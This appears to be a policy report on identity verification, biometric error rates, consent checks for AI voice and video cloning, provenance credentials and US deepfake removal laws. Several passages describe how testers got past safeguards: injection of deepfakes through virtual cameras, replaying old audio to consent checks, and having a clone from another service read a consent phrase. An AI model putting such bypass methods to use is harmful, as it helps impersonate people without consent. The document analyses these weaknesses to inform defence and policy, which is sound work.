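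Applicants can reach Level 2 without a selfie. They can log in to an account connected with their evidence, or return a code that the provider mailed to their address. The mailed code can remain valid for 21 days within the contiguous United States, so this route is slow, and someone who lives with the applicant could intercept the letter. But it gives real people another option when the software keeps failing to match their faces. Providers should offer more than one route at this level, but they don't have to.

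### The errors the standard allows

A false match occurs when software treats two people's faces as the same person's. A false non-match occurs when it fails to recognise that two images show the same person. The standard limits both kinds of error, but not both for every check.

| Check | Limit on accepting impostors | Limit on rejecting real people |
|---|---|---|
| Selfie against a document photograph | 1 false match in 10,000 | 1 false non-match in 100 |
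| Software scan of a physical document | 10% of forgeries | 10% of genuine documents |
| Remote liveness check | Under 7% of impostor attacks | None |
| Detection of injected or forged media | None | None |

For face checks, the standard sets a much stricter limit on wrongly accepting impostors than on wrongly rejecting real people. For document checks, the two limits are the same and very loose. The document limits don't apply when a provider verifies a digital signature stored on a passport's chip, so people with such a passport can avoid the weakest check if the provider supports chip verification.

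The standard also requires that a biometric check perform no more than 25% worse for any demographic group than for the whole population. If 0.6% of all genuine applicants fail the face comparison, the rate for women, older people or people with darker skin can't exceed 0.75%. The provider must use the same matching threshold for everyone. The standard has no equivalent rule for document scanning, so a scanner could comply while rejecting far more licences from one state than from another.

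Some providers also compare a new applicant's face with those of everyone already enrolled, to catch people registering twice. The standard allows up to one false match in 1,000 searches and requires a person to review any match before the provider turns the applicant away, which protects twins, for example. It does not require human review before a provider rejects someone over a failed document scan, though such failures can affect far more people.

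### Injection attacks and forged media

In a presentation attack, the attacker puts something in front of the camera, such as a mask or a photograph on a screen. An injection attack bypasses the camera. For example, the attacker might run software that imitates a phone's camera and feeds the app a deepfake of the victim or a forged image of a document.

A convincing deepfake of the victim should match the victim's photograph, so a good face comparison doesn't help. A liveness check helps somewhat, since the injected video must pass as a living person. Section 3.14 of the standard therefore requires further defences. Providers must look for signs that the images did not come from a real camera, such as a virtual camera or a phone with its built-in restrictions removed. They must also analyse all submitted media for signs of forgery. In a live video session, staff must ask the applicant to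 do unpredictable things, such as passing an object between the camera and her face.

Providers must test their automated forgery detection on known attacks and genuine media, but the standard sets no pass mark. A detector that missed half the forgeries could comply if the provider had tested it and documented the result. The agency or business relying on the check can ask how many forgeries the detector missed. The standard doesn't give applicants that right or require the provider to publish how many genuine selfies the detector flagged. Someone with a modified phone may look suspicious and be unable to find out how often the detector is wrong about people like her.

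In a 2026 law article, *The enforced technical mandate*, Romero-Moreno argues that liveness checks become a "legacy control" once deepfakes arrive through virtual cameras. That may be an overstatement, because in one of the article's own examples, from 2024, a liveness check made an impostor's synthetic face visibly glitch as he tried to infiltrate a federal agency. The article also cites a 2,665% rise in injection attacks, but the figure comes from iProov, which sells defences against them, and a percentage rise does not show how common the attacks are.

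The European technical specification CEN/TS 18099 deals specifically with testing resistance to injection attacks. iProov (2026) recommends that buyers following the NIST guidelines ask for an evaluation under it. The company has a commercial interest in that advice, but a common test would at least let buyers compare products.

### Most of the people rejected can be genuine

Suppose 100,000 genuine people and 1,000 impostors apply to a service that performs exactly at the permitted limits. Each applicant gets one attempt, using one physical document and a selfie. An error in one check does not make an error in another more likely, and the liveness check never rejects a real person.

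The document check rejects 10,000 of the 100,000 genuine applicants, and the face check rejects 1% of the rest, or 900 people. Each impostor has a forged document showing the victim's photograph, and a mask or video of the victim's face. The document check accepts 100 of the forgeries, and the liveness check stops all but about 7 of those impostors. In total, the service rejects 10,900 genuine people and about 993 impostors, so about 92% of the people it rejects are genuine.

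This happens largely because impostors are rare among the applicants. With 10,000 impostors instead of 1,000, about 52% of the rejected people would be genuine. Failing is still evidence that an applicant is an impostor, since these impostors are about nine times as likely to fail as genuine applicants. But with 1,000 impostors, a failure raises the probability that an applicant is an impostor only from 1% to 8%.

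In an impersonation dispute, failing the same check can be a much stronger reason to suspect an impostor. If 70% of reported accounts belong to impostors, a failure raises the probability that an account does to about 96%. A pass lowers it to about 2%, because a genuine person is 127 times as likely to pass as one of these impostors. A platform could reasonably restore an account after a pass and still give another chance to someone who fails.

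The value of a pass depends heavily on how the impostor attacks. The same limits produce very different results for four methods.

| Impostor's method | Passes the document check | Passes the face and liveness checks | Admitted out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged document with the victim's photograph, plus a copy of the victim's face | 10% | 7% | 7 |
| Stolen genuine document, plus a copy of the victim's face | 90% | 7% | 63 |
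| Stolen genuine document, with the thief's own face | 90% | 0.01% | Fewer than 1 |
| Forged document with the victim's details and the thief's own photograph | 10% | 99% | 99 |

The last method doesn't need a deepfake. The thief's face matches the photograph because both are his, and the name and date of birth match official records because he copied them from the victim. If every impostor did this, a pass would lower the probability that the person in the dispute is an impostor only from 70% to about 21%. A service with access to the issuing authority's records could catch him by comparing his selfie with the photograph there. The standard allows that comparison but doesn't require it.

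Retries help genuine applicants most when the first failure was due to chance. If every attempt were independent, a second one would reduce the number of genuine people rejected from 10,900 to about 1,190, but would let about 14 impostors through instead of 7. Retrying doesn't fix a worn licence, though. If half of the rejected people have a document that the software will never accept, at least 5,450 will remain locked out however often they try. Impostors, meanwhile, can try a different forgery each time. With ten independent attempts each, about 68 of the 1,000 impostors would get through.

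A trusted referee is a trained person who may decide a case that the standard process cannot settle. Referees can help people with lasting problems. Suppose they approve 90% of the genuine people rejected on the first attempt and 5% of the impostors. They would then approve 9,810 genuine people and about 50 more impostors. At 15 minutes per case, this would take nearly 3,000 hours, or about a year and a half for one full-time employee. The provider would have to pay for that time, but the cost is modest for a service with 101,000 applicants.

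The example uses one document, but Level 2 often requires two. If software scanned two physical documents for everyone, and the errors were independent and occurred at the same maximum rate, the document checks alone would reject 19,000 genuine people. A more secure process can therefore reject many more real people even when every component meets the standard.

### How commercial products performed

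Fatima and colleagues tested the whole process on people using their own phones. From August 2023 to April 2024, 3,991 people photographed an identity document and took a selfie for each of five commercial products. The researchers reviewed the submissions to exclude fraud, so nearly every rejection was an error.

The best product rejected 10.5% of genuine users. Three others rejected between 14.3% and 15.8%, and the worst rejected 53.1%. The best result is close to the 10.9% in the worked example, although the test also included liveness failures and poor photographs. Participants did not learn whether they had passed, so they had no reason to correct a mistake. But the results leave out people who abandoned the study, who may have had more trouble with the technology.

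One product rejected Black participants and people with darker skin significantly more often than its users as a whole, and another rejected Asian American and Pacific Islander participants significantly less often. Fatima and colleagues call two of the products, including the best one, equitable across all groups, but their test is loose. For the best product, a group's rejection rate could be from 6% to 15% and still count as equitable. A rate of 15% would be 43% higher than average. If NIST's 25% rule applied to the whole process, the highest rate allowed would be about 13%. The range is wide partly because the groups were small, so the study can't rule out differences that would matter to the people affected.

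The General Services Administration (GSA), the federal agency that ran the study, also planned to examine which step caused the most false rejections and whether newer phones did better. GSA would need those answers to decide whether to replace the face software, accept more kinds of documents or explain better how to take the photograph.

The Department of Homeland Security tested the steps separately in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that six of the seven document-checking systems missed the department's threshold for accepting forgeries, rejecting genuine documents, or both. The department set these thresholds itself, so a system that missed one might still meet NIST's limits, but at least two systems would not. One accepted 13.8% of forgeries. The other rejected more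 than 97% of genuine documents and accepted more than 10% of forgeries, so it was over three times as likely to accept a forgery as a genuine document.

The best document checker, made by Microblink, was far better than NIST requires. Microblink reports that it rejected 3.15% of genuine documents and accepted 0.88% of forgeries. With those rates in the worked example, the service would reject about 4,100 genuine people instead of 10,900. They would still make up about 80% of everyone rejected, because so few applicants are impostors.

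Face comparison did better in the rally. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* describes a test of 16 vendors with 1,632 volunteers. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that ten of the systems met all the department's thresholds, but three failed to match genuine people more than half the time. Some couldn't properly extract the photograph from the identity document.

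The same test showed that an average false match rate can understate the risk. When an impostor was demographically similar to the victim, the median system's rate was 11 times as high. A thief with several stolen licences would naturally choose one belonging to someone who looks like him. If a system just met NIST's limit of 1 in 10,000 and its false match rate rose by the same factor, it would accept about 1 such thief in 900. That is still a low rate, so the document check remains the larger concern.

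Some liveness checks do well at either stopping attacks or accepting real people, but not both. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that eight of the 12 passive systems, which analyse a selfie without asking the user to do anything, met the department's threshold for accepting real people, but only one met the threshold for stopping attacks. One of the six active systems, which require the user to interact with the check, stopped every attack but rejected about 6% of real people. The NIST standard doesn't limit those rejections. A provider need not accept such a severe trade-off, since the best passive system rejected fewer than 0.5% of real people and let through 1.7% of attacks.

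Real people can also fail because of the lighting or the way their picture is taken. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, tested nine passive systems on selfies from 634 volunteers. The vendors had set their systems to reject 1% of real people. Under office lighting, with staff guiding the volunteers, the systems rejected 4% on average. When volunteers followed instructions on the screen and the app took the picture automatically, the average was 8%, and in low light it was 14%. A few poor systems account for many of these rejections, as the medians in the three conditions were 0%, 2% and 4%.

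Rejection rates also varied by phone. In low light, one system rejected 66% of real people on an iPhone 14 but 4% on a Samsung Galaxy S22. Turning on a lamp or borrowing another phone might therefore help a rejected applicant more than sending more documents. If liveness checks in the worked example rejected 8% of the people who passed everything else, another 7,100 genuine applicants would fail.

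Paravision, which makes the best passive liveness system, reports that in these tests the department also found higher error rates among older users on some active systems. But Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance* reports that the more effective face-matching systems in an earlier round performed consistently across demographic groups. A provider that chooses its software carefully can probably avoid much of the disparity.

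### Who carries the burden after a failure

An applicant has to prove who she is, and that burden usually stays with her after a rejection. The provider must offer a way to complain about failures, delays and other problems, make it easy to find and use, and assess whether it works. But the redress rules in the identity-proofing volume set no deadline for an answer and do not require the provider to compensate someone it wrongly rejected. The applicant remains without the account unless a later review succeeds.

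She may also have trouble learning what went wrong. Providers must stop unsuccessful applicants from working out which of their details match official records, because a thief could use that information to correct stolen data. The precaution is sensible, but a real person whose date of birth is wrong in a state database can't easily correct an error that the provider won't identify. A referee who can see the mismatch could ask her for the right evidence without telling every failed applicant which detail was wrong.

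The standard recommends trusted referees for people who fail automated checks, but it doesn't require providers to offer them. A provider that does must train its referees to examine documents, compare faces and recognise signs of coercion, and must tell the public how to reach them. A referee could approve a woman whose licence still shows her previous surname after seeing evidence of the change. He must record his decision and the reasons for any rejection, but the standard doesn't explicitly require him to give her those reasons.

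Someone without enough documents may also need a person to vouch for her, whom the standard calls an applicant reference. A shelter worker, for example, might confirm who a homeless applicant is. Providers should consider allowing references for adults and must support them for applicants under 18. A reference must first pass identity proofing at the same level or higher, and might have to prove the relationship. These checks give the provider some protection against invented references, but an applicant without papers then needs to know someone who has them and is willing to share them.

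When a thief enrols using someone else's identity, the victim doesn't have to prove anything in advance, but the enrolment stands until she or somebody else challenges it. After every successful enrolment, the provider must send a notice to a postal address or phone number that it has validated, although email is enough at Level 1. The notice must explain how to disown the enrolment. At Level 2 the provider should send it by post, which makes it harder for a thief to intercept from a distance, though a relative who collects the mail could still hide it.

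When someone reports that she didn't make an enrolment in her name, the provider must respond under its fraud and redress policies. The standard doesn't specify how much she must prove. Asking her for a selfie and a copy of her licence would make little sense if the thief had already passed with convincing versions of both. The provider could instead examine the device and address used for the enrolment, since it can do this more easily than she can.

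People who pass get some protection from having to start again. The provider must record what kind of document it checked, who issued it and how it verified the applicant. If he later needs a higher assurance level, the provider should avoid checking the same evidence again unless there are signs of fraud, the evidence has become invalid or he has been inactive for a long time. If the provider suspends his account, it must tell him why and how to seek redress. Facebook, which repeatedly made the Indianapolis lawyer scan his licence, does not have to follow these rules.

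## What AI providers ask of the people who use their tools

Most removal requests and likeness searches start after someone has posted a copy. The company whose software makes the copy can act earlier, by asking the user for proof before it generates anything. This puts the burden of proof on the user and protects the person copied by default, because a user without proof gets no digital replica.

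Providers use identity checks to establish who the user is, and consent checks to establish whether the person whose face or voice the tool will copy has agreed. A user with a genuine passport can still clone a neighbour's voice without asking her, and users can clone their own voices without giving their names. Preventing unauthorised replicas therefore depends mainly on consent checks. Identity checks are more useful afterwards, for finding out who made a fake.

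### From a ticked box to a spoken phrase

In March 2025 the US consumer group Consumer Reports assessed voice-cloning products from six companies. It concluded in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* that four lacked basic protection against unauthorised cloning. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo required users only to tick a box saying that the speaker had agreed, according to NBC Miami. Resemble AI required a recording made in real time, but the testers got round this by playing old audio from a computer. Descript asked for a specific spoken statement, which was hard to fake without another cloning service.

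A ticked box is almost worthless as evidence because a fraudster ticks it as readily as an honest user. The fraudster's false statement is then on record, which gives the provider a clear reason to close the account, but only after somebody notices the fake.

Speechify has since changed the rules for its API, which lets other companies' software use its voices. Developers used to supply the speaker's name and email address. According to Speechify's *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent*, the company ended this option on September 23, 2026, without its usual 12 months' notice, because unchecked cloning was "a safety liability". The speaker now reads a single-use phrase aloud, and Speechify compares the recording with both the phrase and the voice to be cloned. According to its *Voice cloning consent*, Speechify keeps the recording as evidence and does not accept someone else's word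 that the speaker agreed. Voices cloned under the old rule still work, including any whose speakers never agreed.

The API change may not extend to Speechify's consumer products. Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which law students prepared in July, describes a script that users were supposed to read before cloning a voice. Speechify didn't check whether they had read it, and they could upload an audio file instead. The testers cloned Joe Biden's voice from a speech and made the clone repeat the robocall message that scammers had used during New Hampshire's 2024 primary. The complaint is an advocacy document, but Speechify or a regulator could easily repeat the test.

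ElevenLabs' *Instant Voice Cloning* recommends one or two minutes of audio for the company's quicker service, which still asks users to confirm that they have the right and consent to use the voice. For a professional clone, the speaker must also record new samples, which ElevenLabs compares with the longer recordings supplied for the clone. *Can I create a Professional Voice Clone of someone else's voice?* rules out cloning another person's voice this way, even with their consent. That person has to make the clone in their own account and share it through a private link.

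The stricter check applies to the more accurate clone. But Limebear's *Instant vs. Professional Voice Cloning* describes even an instant clone as "a convincing likeness", which may be good enough for a scammer phoning someone's grandmother. Biometric Update reports that ElevenLabs also blocks the voices of hundreds of public figures. A private person is unlikely to be on that list, so she has much less protection than a senator.

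OpenAI requires two recordings from the same person, one of a fixed consent phrase and one of the voice to copy. It limits voice copying to approved customers. *Custom Voices*, a developer guide from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, lists an audio file as the only required field and describes no consent step. xAI's service is available only in the United States, and not in Illinois, probably because of that state's strict biometric privacy law.

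Companies that make talking video avatars often ask the person being copied to record their consent live. HeyGen's *Recording your Consent Video* requires a short live statement, which the person can record on their own phone by scanning a QR code. Only enterprise customers may upload a file instead. Synthesia's *Photo Avatars Content Moderation* describes a live video in which the person in the photograph gives consent and reads out a passcode. Reviewers may refuse if the person seems confused or coerced.

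| Generator | What the maker must supply | What the provider refuses |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs instant clone | A confirmation of the right and consent to clone the voice | Celebrity and other high-risk voices |
| ElevenLabs professional clone | New recordings that match the longer samples | Anyone else's voice, even with consent |
| Speechify API | The speaker's recording of a single-use phrase | A consent recording in a different voice |
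| OpenAI voice from a recording | The speaker's recording of a fixed phrase, and a matching sample | Customers without approval for the feature |
| HeyGen video avatar | A live consent video from the person copied | A consent video showing a different person |
| Synthesia photo avatar | A photograph, and a live video of the same person reading a passcode | Celebrities, historical figures and dead people |

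### What a matching voice proves

Speechify checks that the consent recording and the sample contain the same voice, but not whether a living person produced either of them. A thief could clone a woman's voice with a laxer service, have the clone read Speechify's phrase, and submit the result with a genuine clip of her. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent*, which proposes a similar check for developers to build into their own tools, acknowledges this weakness. The protection a strict service offers therefore depends partly on how careful other services are.

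Using a new phrase for each attempt defeats someone who has only old recordings. A fixed phrase is less effective because a thief who has a recording of a woman reading OpenAI's phrase could try to reuse it, although he would also need access to an approved account. A video with a changing passcode is harder to fake because both the face and the voice must be convincing. D-ID's *What is the consent process for creating an Express Avatar* describes a version that accepts only webcam recordings, though an attacker might still use an injection attack to feed it false video.

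Even a genuine consent recording may leave the terms unclear. OpenAI's phrase gives permission to create a synthetic voice model but doesn't mention what the voice may be used to say. Microsoft has speakers name themselves and the company that will use the voice, which would help in a dispute over who had permission. An actor who agreed to have her voice cloned for a museum guide might still object to hearing the clone in a political advertisement. To prevent that, she would need a contract that limits the clone's use.

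A woman who finds an unauthorised clone of her voice can report it to ElevenLabs through its *Prohibited Use Policy*, but she first has to suspect that the clone came from ElevenLabs. The company offers a public classifier for recognising its own audio, but a negative result would leave every other generator as a possible source. After she complains, a provider can compare her voice with the consent recording if it kept one, but it has little to check beyond the user's account if it only accepted a ticked box.

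### What became of Sora's consent system

OpenAI tried to give people continuing control over their likenesses in Sora, the video app it launched in September 2025. To appear in videos, a user recorded herself, and the app scanned her face and ran a liveness check, according to TIME (2025). OpenAI said in *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) that she could choose who used the resulting "character", withdraw permission at any time, and see and delete every video containing it, including other people's drafts. OpenAI also said it took measures to block depictions of public figures who hadn't created characters.

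The safeguards were not reliable at first. Reality Defender, a deepfake detection company, told TIME that it had bypassed them within 24 hours. Users also generated the actor Bryan Cranston's face and voice without his consent. The Decoder reports that OpenAI called these "unintentional generations" and strengthened its safeguards. Cranston's case shows that checking the people who create characters is not enough if the model can produce a famous person's face without a character.

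Dead people could not record themselves. OPB's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026) reports that OpenAI restricted videos of figures such as Martin Luther King Jr. only after family estates and an actors' union protested. Until then, the families had to find the videos and object.

By March 2026 OpenAI also let people make videos from photographs of family and friends. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) required users to attest that everyone shown had consented, much like the ticked boxes in the Consumer Reports test. OpenAI applied stricter content rules to these videos than to characters, and always watermarked them when users shared them. These measures limit what a dishonest user can make, but they give the person in the photograph no say beforehand.

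A day after OpenAI published that description, it announced that it would close Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that the company did so to narrow its focus and save computing power, so the closure is not evidence that consent checks are unworkable. The app closed on April 26, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* set September 24 as the API's end date. People who had appeared in videos lost the screen for reviewing and deleting them, while any copies that others had downloaded could keep circulating.

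### Identity checks on Claude

Anthropic asks some users of Claude, its AI model, to prove who they are. Claude is mainly used for text and code, so the check is aimed at misuse in general and doesn't cover whether anyone has consented to being replicated. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, users may be asked when they try to use certain capabilities, during routine platform integrity checks, or as part of other safety and compliance measures. Anthropic doesn't list the capabilities, so users can't easily tell in advance whether they will need an identity document.

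To verify her identity with Anthropic, a user must have an original, physical photo ID from a government, such as a passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may also have to take a live selfie. Anthropic refuses scans, photocopies, student cards and temporary paper IDs, so someone who has only a temporary paper licence after a renewal would need another document. It also refuses digital IDs, including mobile driving licences. Refusing them simplifies the process, but a mobile licence can carry the issuer's digital signature, which is often better evidence than a photograph of a plastic card.

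An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the images. Anthropic can view them on Persona's systems, for example to review an appeal, and says it does not train its models on them. Persona may use the data to run the check and to improve its fraud prevention. A user gets several attempts to pass and, if they all fail, can ask Anthropic for help through a form. If Anthropic bans the account, the user has to go through a separate appeal process.

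In October 2026 some holders of Russian passports complained that they had lost their accounts after completing the check. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026), drawing on a report by the news site Meduza, describes a paying subscriber living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Anthropic supports Claude. The subscriber submitted a Russian passport and lost access immediately: "No explanation, no warning, just suspended." Users in Georgia and Armenia reported similar experiences.

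Anthropic had not confirmed that nationality was the cause. Its published guidance lists creating an account from an unsupported location as a reason for suspension, but does not list Russian citizenship. A passport is weak evidence of where someone created an account, because it shows citizenship, not residence. But Anthropic may have asked these users for identification because it already suspected them of something else. One user shared an unauthenticated message saying that automated systems had found "a large number of signals" of policy violations and that staff had reviewed them.

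The complaints don't show which of these explanations is right, because Russian passport holders who passed had no reason to post. Anthropic could compare how often it suspends Russian and other passport holders who live in supported countries and were asked for ID for the same reason. In the meantime, it could tell each suspended user specifically why they were suspended. If the problem was location, the subscriber in New Zealand could then send proof of residence.

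OpenAI controls voice copying by vetting the customer. Any API customer can create a synthetic voice from a written description, but OpenAI tells users not to request an imitation of a named person. To copy a voice from a recording, an organisation has to contact OpenAI's sales team and get approval. This keeps the riskier feature away from most users without requiring identity documents from all of them, but an independent audiobook narrator may struggle to get access even to clone her own voice.

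### Watermarks and content credentials

Watermarks and content credentials can help people tell where an AI-generated file came from. A watermark is a mark in the picture or sound itself, either visible or detectable only by software. A content credential is a signed record attached to the file. OpenAI and ElevenLabs both use the standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA).

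To make such a record, a camera or an AI tool saves facts about the file, such as which software produced it. It also computes a hash, a short code that changes if someone alters the file, and signs the record with a private cryptographic key. Anyone can then use the matching public key to check that the holder of the private key signed the record, and compare the file with its hash to check that it hasn't changed.

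A valid signature doesn't prove that everything in the record is true. If someone photographs a deepfake on a screen, the camera can correctly sign a record that it took the photograph. A record from Sora would be strong evidence that a video is AI-generated, but wouldn't show whether the person in it agreed to appear.

A missing record proves much less than an intact one. A screenshot, screen recording or format conversion can lose the original metadata, and many cameras never create a signed record. Suppose a platform thinks there is a 70% chance that a disputed video is fake. If 10% of genuine videos have an intact camera record and no fakes do, a missing camera record raises that probability only to 72%. If 30% of fakes still have a generator's label and no genuine videos do, a missing label lowers the probability only from 70% to 62%. A platform that treated unsigned footage as fake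 would mostly penalize witnesses who filmed with ordinary phones.

Watermarks can survive some conversions that remove metadata, but people can crop out visible ones, and watermarks can't identify output from generators that never add them. OpenAI also kept internal search tools for tracing videos back to Sora, and ElevenLabs says it can trace all its audio to the responsible user. How useful that trace is depends on how well the company checked the user's identity. According to the draft complaint against Speechify, an email address was enough to open an account, so tracing audio to a Speechify user might yield only a false name.

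### Whether providers should be liable

One argument for holding providers responsible is that it is easier for the maker of a voice clone to show consent than for the person copied to show she never gave it. She can only say that she didn't consent, whereas an honest maker usually knows the speaker and can ask her to read a phrase. The provider can require that recording before creating the clone.

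Suppose people ask a service to make 1,000 voice clones, 50 of them without the speaker's consent. If the other 950 speakers each spend 30 seconds recording their consent, that takes about eight hours in total. If finding and reporting each unauthorised clone takes the person copied five hours, the check saves time overall once it stops two of the 50. If the service also wrongly rejects 38 genuine speakers and each spends an hour getting help, the check has to stop ten. That is still a modest target, and the calculation leaves out the money that victims of scams lose.

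*Deepfake Liability* (Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky, 2026) argues that US courts should apply product liability to companies that make generative AI. It focuses on sexual deepfakes, whose creators are hard to identify and often cannot pay damages. Section 230, a US law, protects platforms from liability for much of what users post. The companies that make the tools profit from them and can add safeguards. A tool that lets users anonymously create untraceable sexual images of identifiable people could therefore have a design defect, just as an unsafe machine could.

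The Consumer Federation of America argues that Speechify is liable for its own design and marketing. The federation's draft complaint asks regulators to use existing consumer protection law, separately from newer statutes on digital replicas. Consumer Reports' *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down* reports a petition with a similar aim.

Liability would have less effect on models that people run on their own computers. In *Combatting deepfakes*, Miotti and Wasil (2024), of the campaign group Control AI, point out that a developer can't monitor or withdraw such a tool once someone has downloaded it. Someone with the source code can also remove a consent check. Miotti and Wasil would still hold developers liable for failing to take reasonable precautions before release. They would also require companies that provide models to monitor users and restrict malicious ones, which they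 compare to the identity checks banks perform.

Strict rules for hosted services would push some determined fraudsters towards downloaded models, but could still stop a schoolchild who wants to humiliate a classmate and would give up if an easy website refused. The benefit depends on how many abusers would give up that easily. A regulator could get some idea from whether reports of unauthorised clones fall overall after a popular service tightens its checks, or merely shift to other tools.

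False refusals harm some people more than the time calculation suggests. ElevenLabs' *Safety* acknowledges that safeguards sometimes block legitimate users, and describes restoring voices to people who have lost the ability to speak. Such a person may have hours of old recordings but be unable to read a new phrase aloud. If every provider required live speech to avoid liability, she could lose access to her own voice. A trained reviewer could instead accept a video call in which she types her agreement, together with evidence that the recordings are hers.

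Providers can also collect less data by keeping the two checks separate. To confirm that a singer agrees to a clone of her voice, a provider needs to hear her read a phrase but does not necessarily need her passport. Speechify asks for a full name with each phrase, although it does not need the name to match the voices.

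## Removal laws and who must prove what in a notice

AI providers' consent checks can't prevent every fake. Once a fake is online, the person it shows has to ask for its removal, and some laws specify how platforms must respond. The request, called a notice, is usually a signed statement with little proof attached. The platform may have to act on it before hearing from whoever posted the material.

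Suppose an adult performer posts a genuine explicit clip of herself, and someone reports it as a deepfake of a famous actor who looks like her. The performer's options depend on which law the complainant uses.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act: 48 hours and no counter-notice

The US TAKE IT DOWN Act covers intimate images published without the consent of the person shown, including AI-generated ones. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) explains that publishing such images became a federal crime, in certain circumstances, when the president signed the Act on May 19, 2025. Platforms had another year to set up a removal process. Guidance from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) lists social media, messaging, image and video sharing, and gaming among the services covered.

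The person in the image, or someone she authorises, must send a signed written request that identifies the image, gives contact details and briefly states a good-faith belief that the image is not consensual. According to PolicyRisk's copy of the statute, the request should also include "any relevant information" that would help the platform to determine this. She doesn't have to send an identity document or swear to anything under penalty of perjury. This light burden makes sense for real victims, because a woman whose former partner posts a private video has no document proving that she refused.

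The platform must remove the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. If it doesn't, it risks a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation. The Act protects it from liability for removing an image in good faith, even if the image turns out not to qualify, according to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq.

These rules give the platform a reason to remove images even when the request is probably invalid. Suppose a mistaken removal costs it $5 in lost revenue, and ignoring a valid request carries a 1% chance of one full penalty, for an expected cost of about $531. Considering only money, the platform should remove any image if the request has more than about a 1% chance of being valid. A platform that valued its performers more would set a higher threshold, but the Act gives it no incentive to do so.

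In the example, the platform would probably remove the performer's clip. It could argue that the request is invalid because the clip doesn't show the actor, but it has two days to decide and bears the risk of being wrong. The Act doesn't require the platform to tell the performer about the request, gives her no counter-notice, and sets no specific penalty for a false request. She may have excellent evidence, such as uncut footage and the identity records that US law requires producers of explicit material to keep. But she can present it only through the platform's ordinary appeal process, if it has one.

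A mistake on one platform can also spread to others. The FTC's *TIDA Stakeholder Letter* suggests that platforms share hashes of removed images of adults with StopNCII.org, so that other platforms can block the same files. This spares victims from chasing every copy. But if a platform shared the hash of the performer's clip, other sites could block it without ever receiving a complaint.

A counter-notice would be risky if it restored material automatically. Under US copyright law, a platform that receives a valid counter-notice normally restores the material unless the complainant sues. With the same rule here, an abusive former partner could get a private video restored by signing a form, and the woman in it would have about two weeks to go to court. A platform could instead remove a performer's clip within 48 hours, ask her for the original footage, and restore the clip only if staff were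 convinced that she was the person in it and had agreed to its publication. This would not delay removal for real victims.

The FTC has focused its enforcement on complainants' reports. On May 19, 2026, it opened a website where victims can report platforms that ignore valid removal requests or have no removal process (FTC, 2026). Its September advice, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), directs victims to the site if a platform has not removed the image or replied after 48 hours. Neither kind of report covers a performer whose lawful video was taken down.

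The FTC has also written to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a sexual image. It told them they appeared to be breaking the law by giving victims no way to request removal. According to the FTC's template, the letter is not a formal determination of a violation. Since the letters concern missing removal processes, they are weak evidence of how well large social networks meet the 48-hour deadline.

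### What the NO FAKES Act would protect

An actor whose face appears in a fake investment advertisement can't use the TAKE IT DOWN Act, because the image isn't intimate. The NO FAKES Act, a bill that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved in June 2026, would help her. It would give everyone a property right in their voice and visual likeness, and make people liable for publishing digital replicas without permission.

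Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reports that the committee amended the bill to limit liability for coincidental resemblances and to set out how heirs can register the rights of people who have died. The sponsors' substitute text, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), contains both changes, so it is probably the version the committee approved.

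That text defines a digital replica as a new, computer-generated and highly realistic representation that others can readily identify as a particular person. It must show the person in something they didn't perform, or materially change the character of something they did perform. Paige Davis, whose reposted video combined her own voice with a stranger's face, might therefore have a claim based on her voice. Murphy Campbell could probably use the bill against AI covers in her voice, but not against a false Content ID claim on her real recordings.

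For a living adult, a licence would have to be in writing, describe the intended uses in reasonable detail and last no more than ten years, unless a union agreement on digital replicas governed it. An actor who licensed her voice for a museum guide would then have a stronger argument against its use in a political advertisement.

The right would last for ten years after death. Heirs could renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after death, by showing continued public use, such as a recording still on sale. The heirs of Blaze Foley, who died in 1989, could probably register his rights if his records have stayed on sale.

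The bill is more lenient towards makers of AI tools, who would be liable only for tools designed, marketed or mainly useful for copying specifically identified people without permission. A general voice-cloning service that asks users only to tick a consent box would probably not be liable, unless it advertised particular people's voices.

### A signature for the complainant, a notary for the respondent

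To have a replica removed under the NO FAKES Act, a complainant would have to identify the person copied and the material, give contact details, and state a good-faith belief that nobody authorised the replica and that none of the bill's exceptions for speech applies. An electronic signature would be enough. A representative would have to declare their authority under penalty of perjury, but nobody would have to swear that the material was fake. A record company with an exclusive contract could complain about a replica of its singer.

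The platform would then have to remove the material "as soon as is technologically and practically feasible" and take reasonable steps to tell both sides promptly. A platform that mainly hosts users' uploads would also have to remove later uploads of the same file. If the performer in the example posted her clip again, the platform would have to remove that copy too.

Earlier drafts gave uploaders no formal way to object, as the law firm Manatt explains in *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. The 2026 bill adds a counter-notice, but the uploader has to do much more than the complainant:

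- sign on paper in front of a notary
- state under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake, and give a specific reason
- accept the jurisdiction of a US federal court
- agree to accept legal papers from the complainant

The Free Speech Coalition, the adult industry's trade group, points out in *NO FAKES Act of 2026 (US S.4591)* that copyright law accepts an electronic signature on a counter-notice. The platform would also send the complainant a copy with the uploader's contact details, so a performer with a stage name might have to reveal her legal name to whoever reported her.

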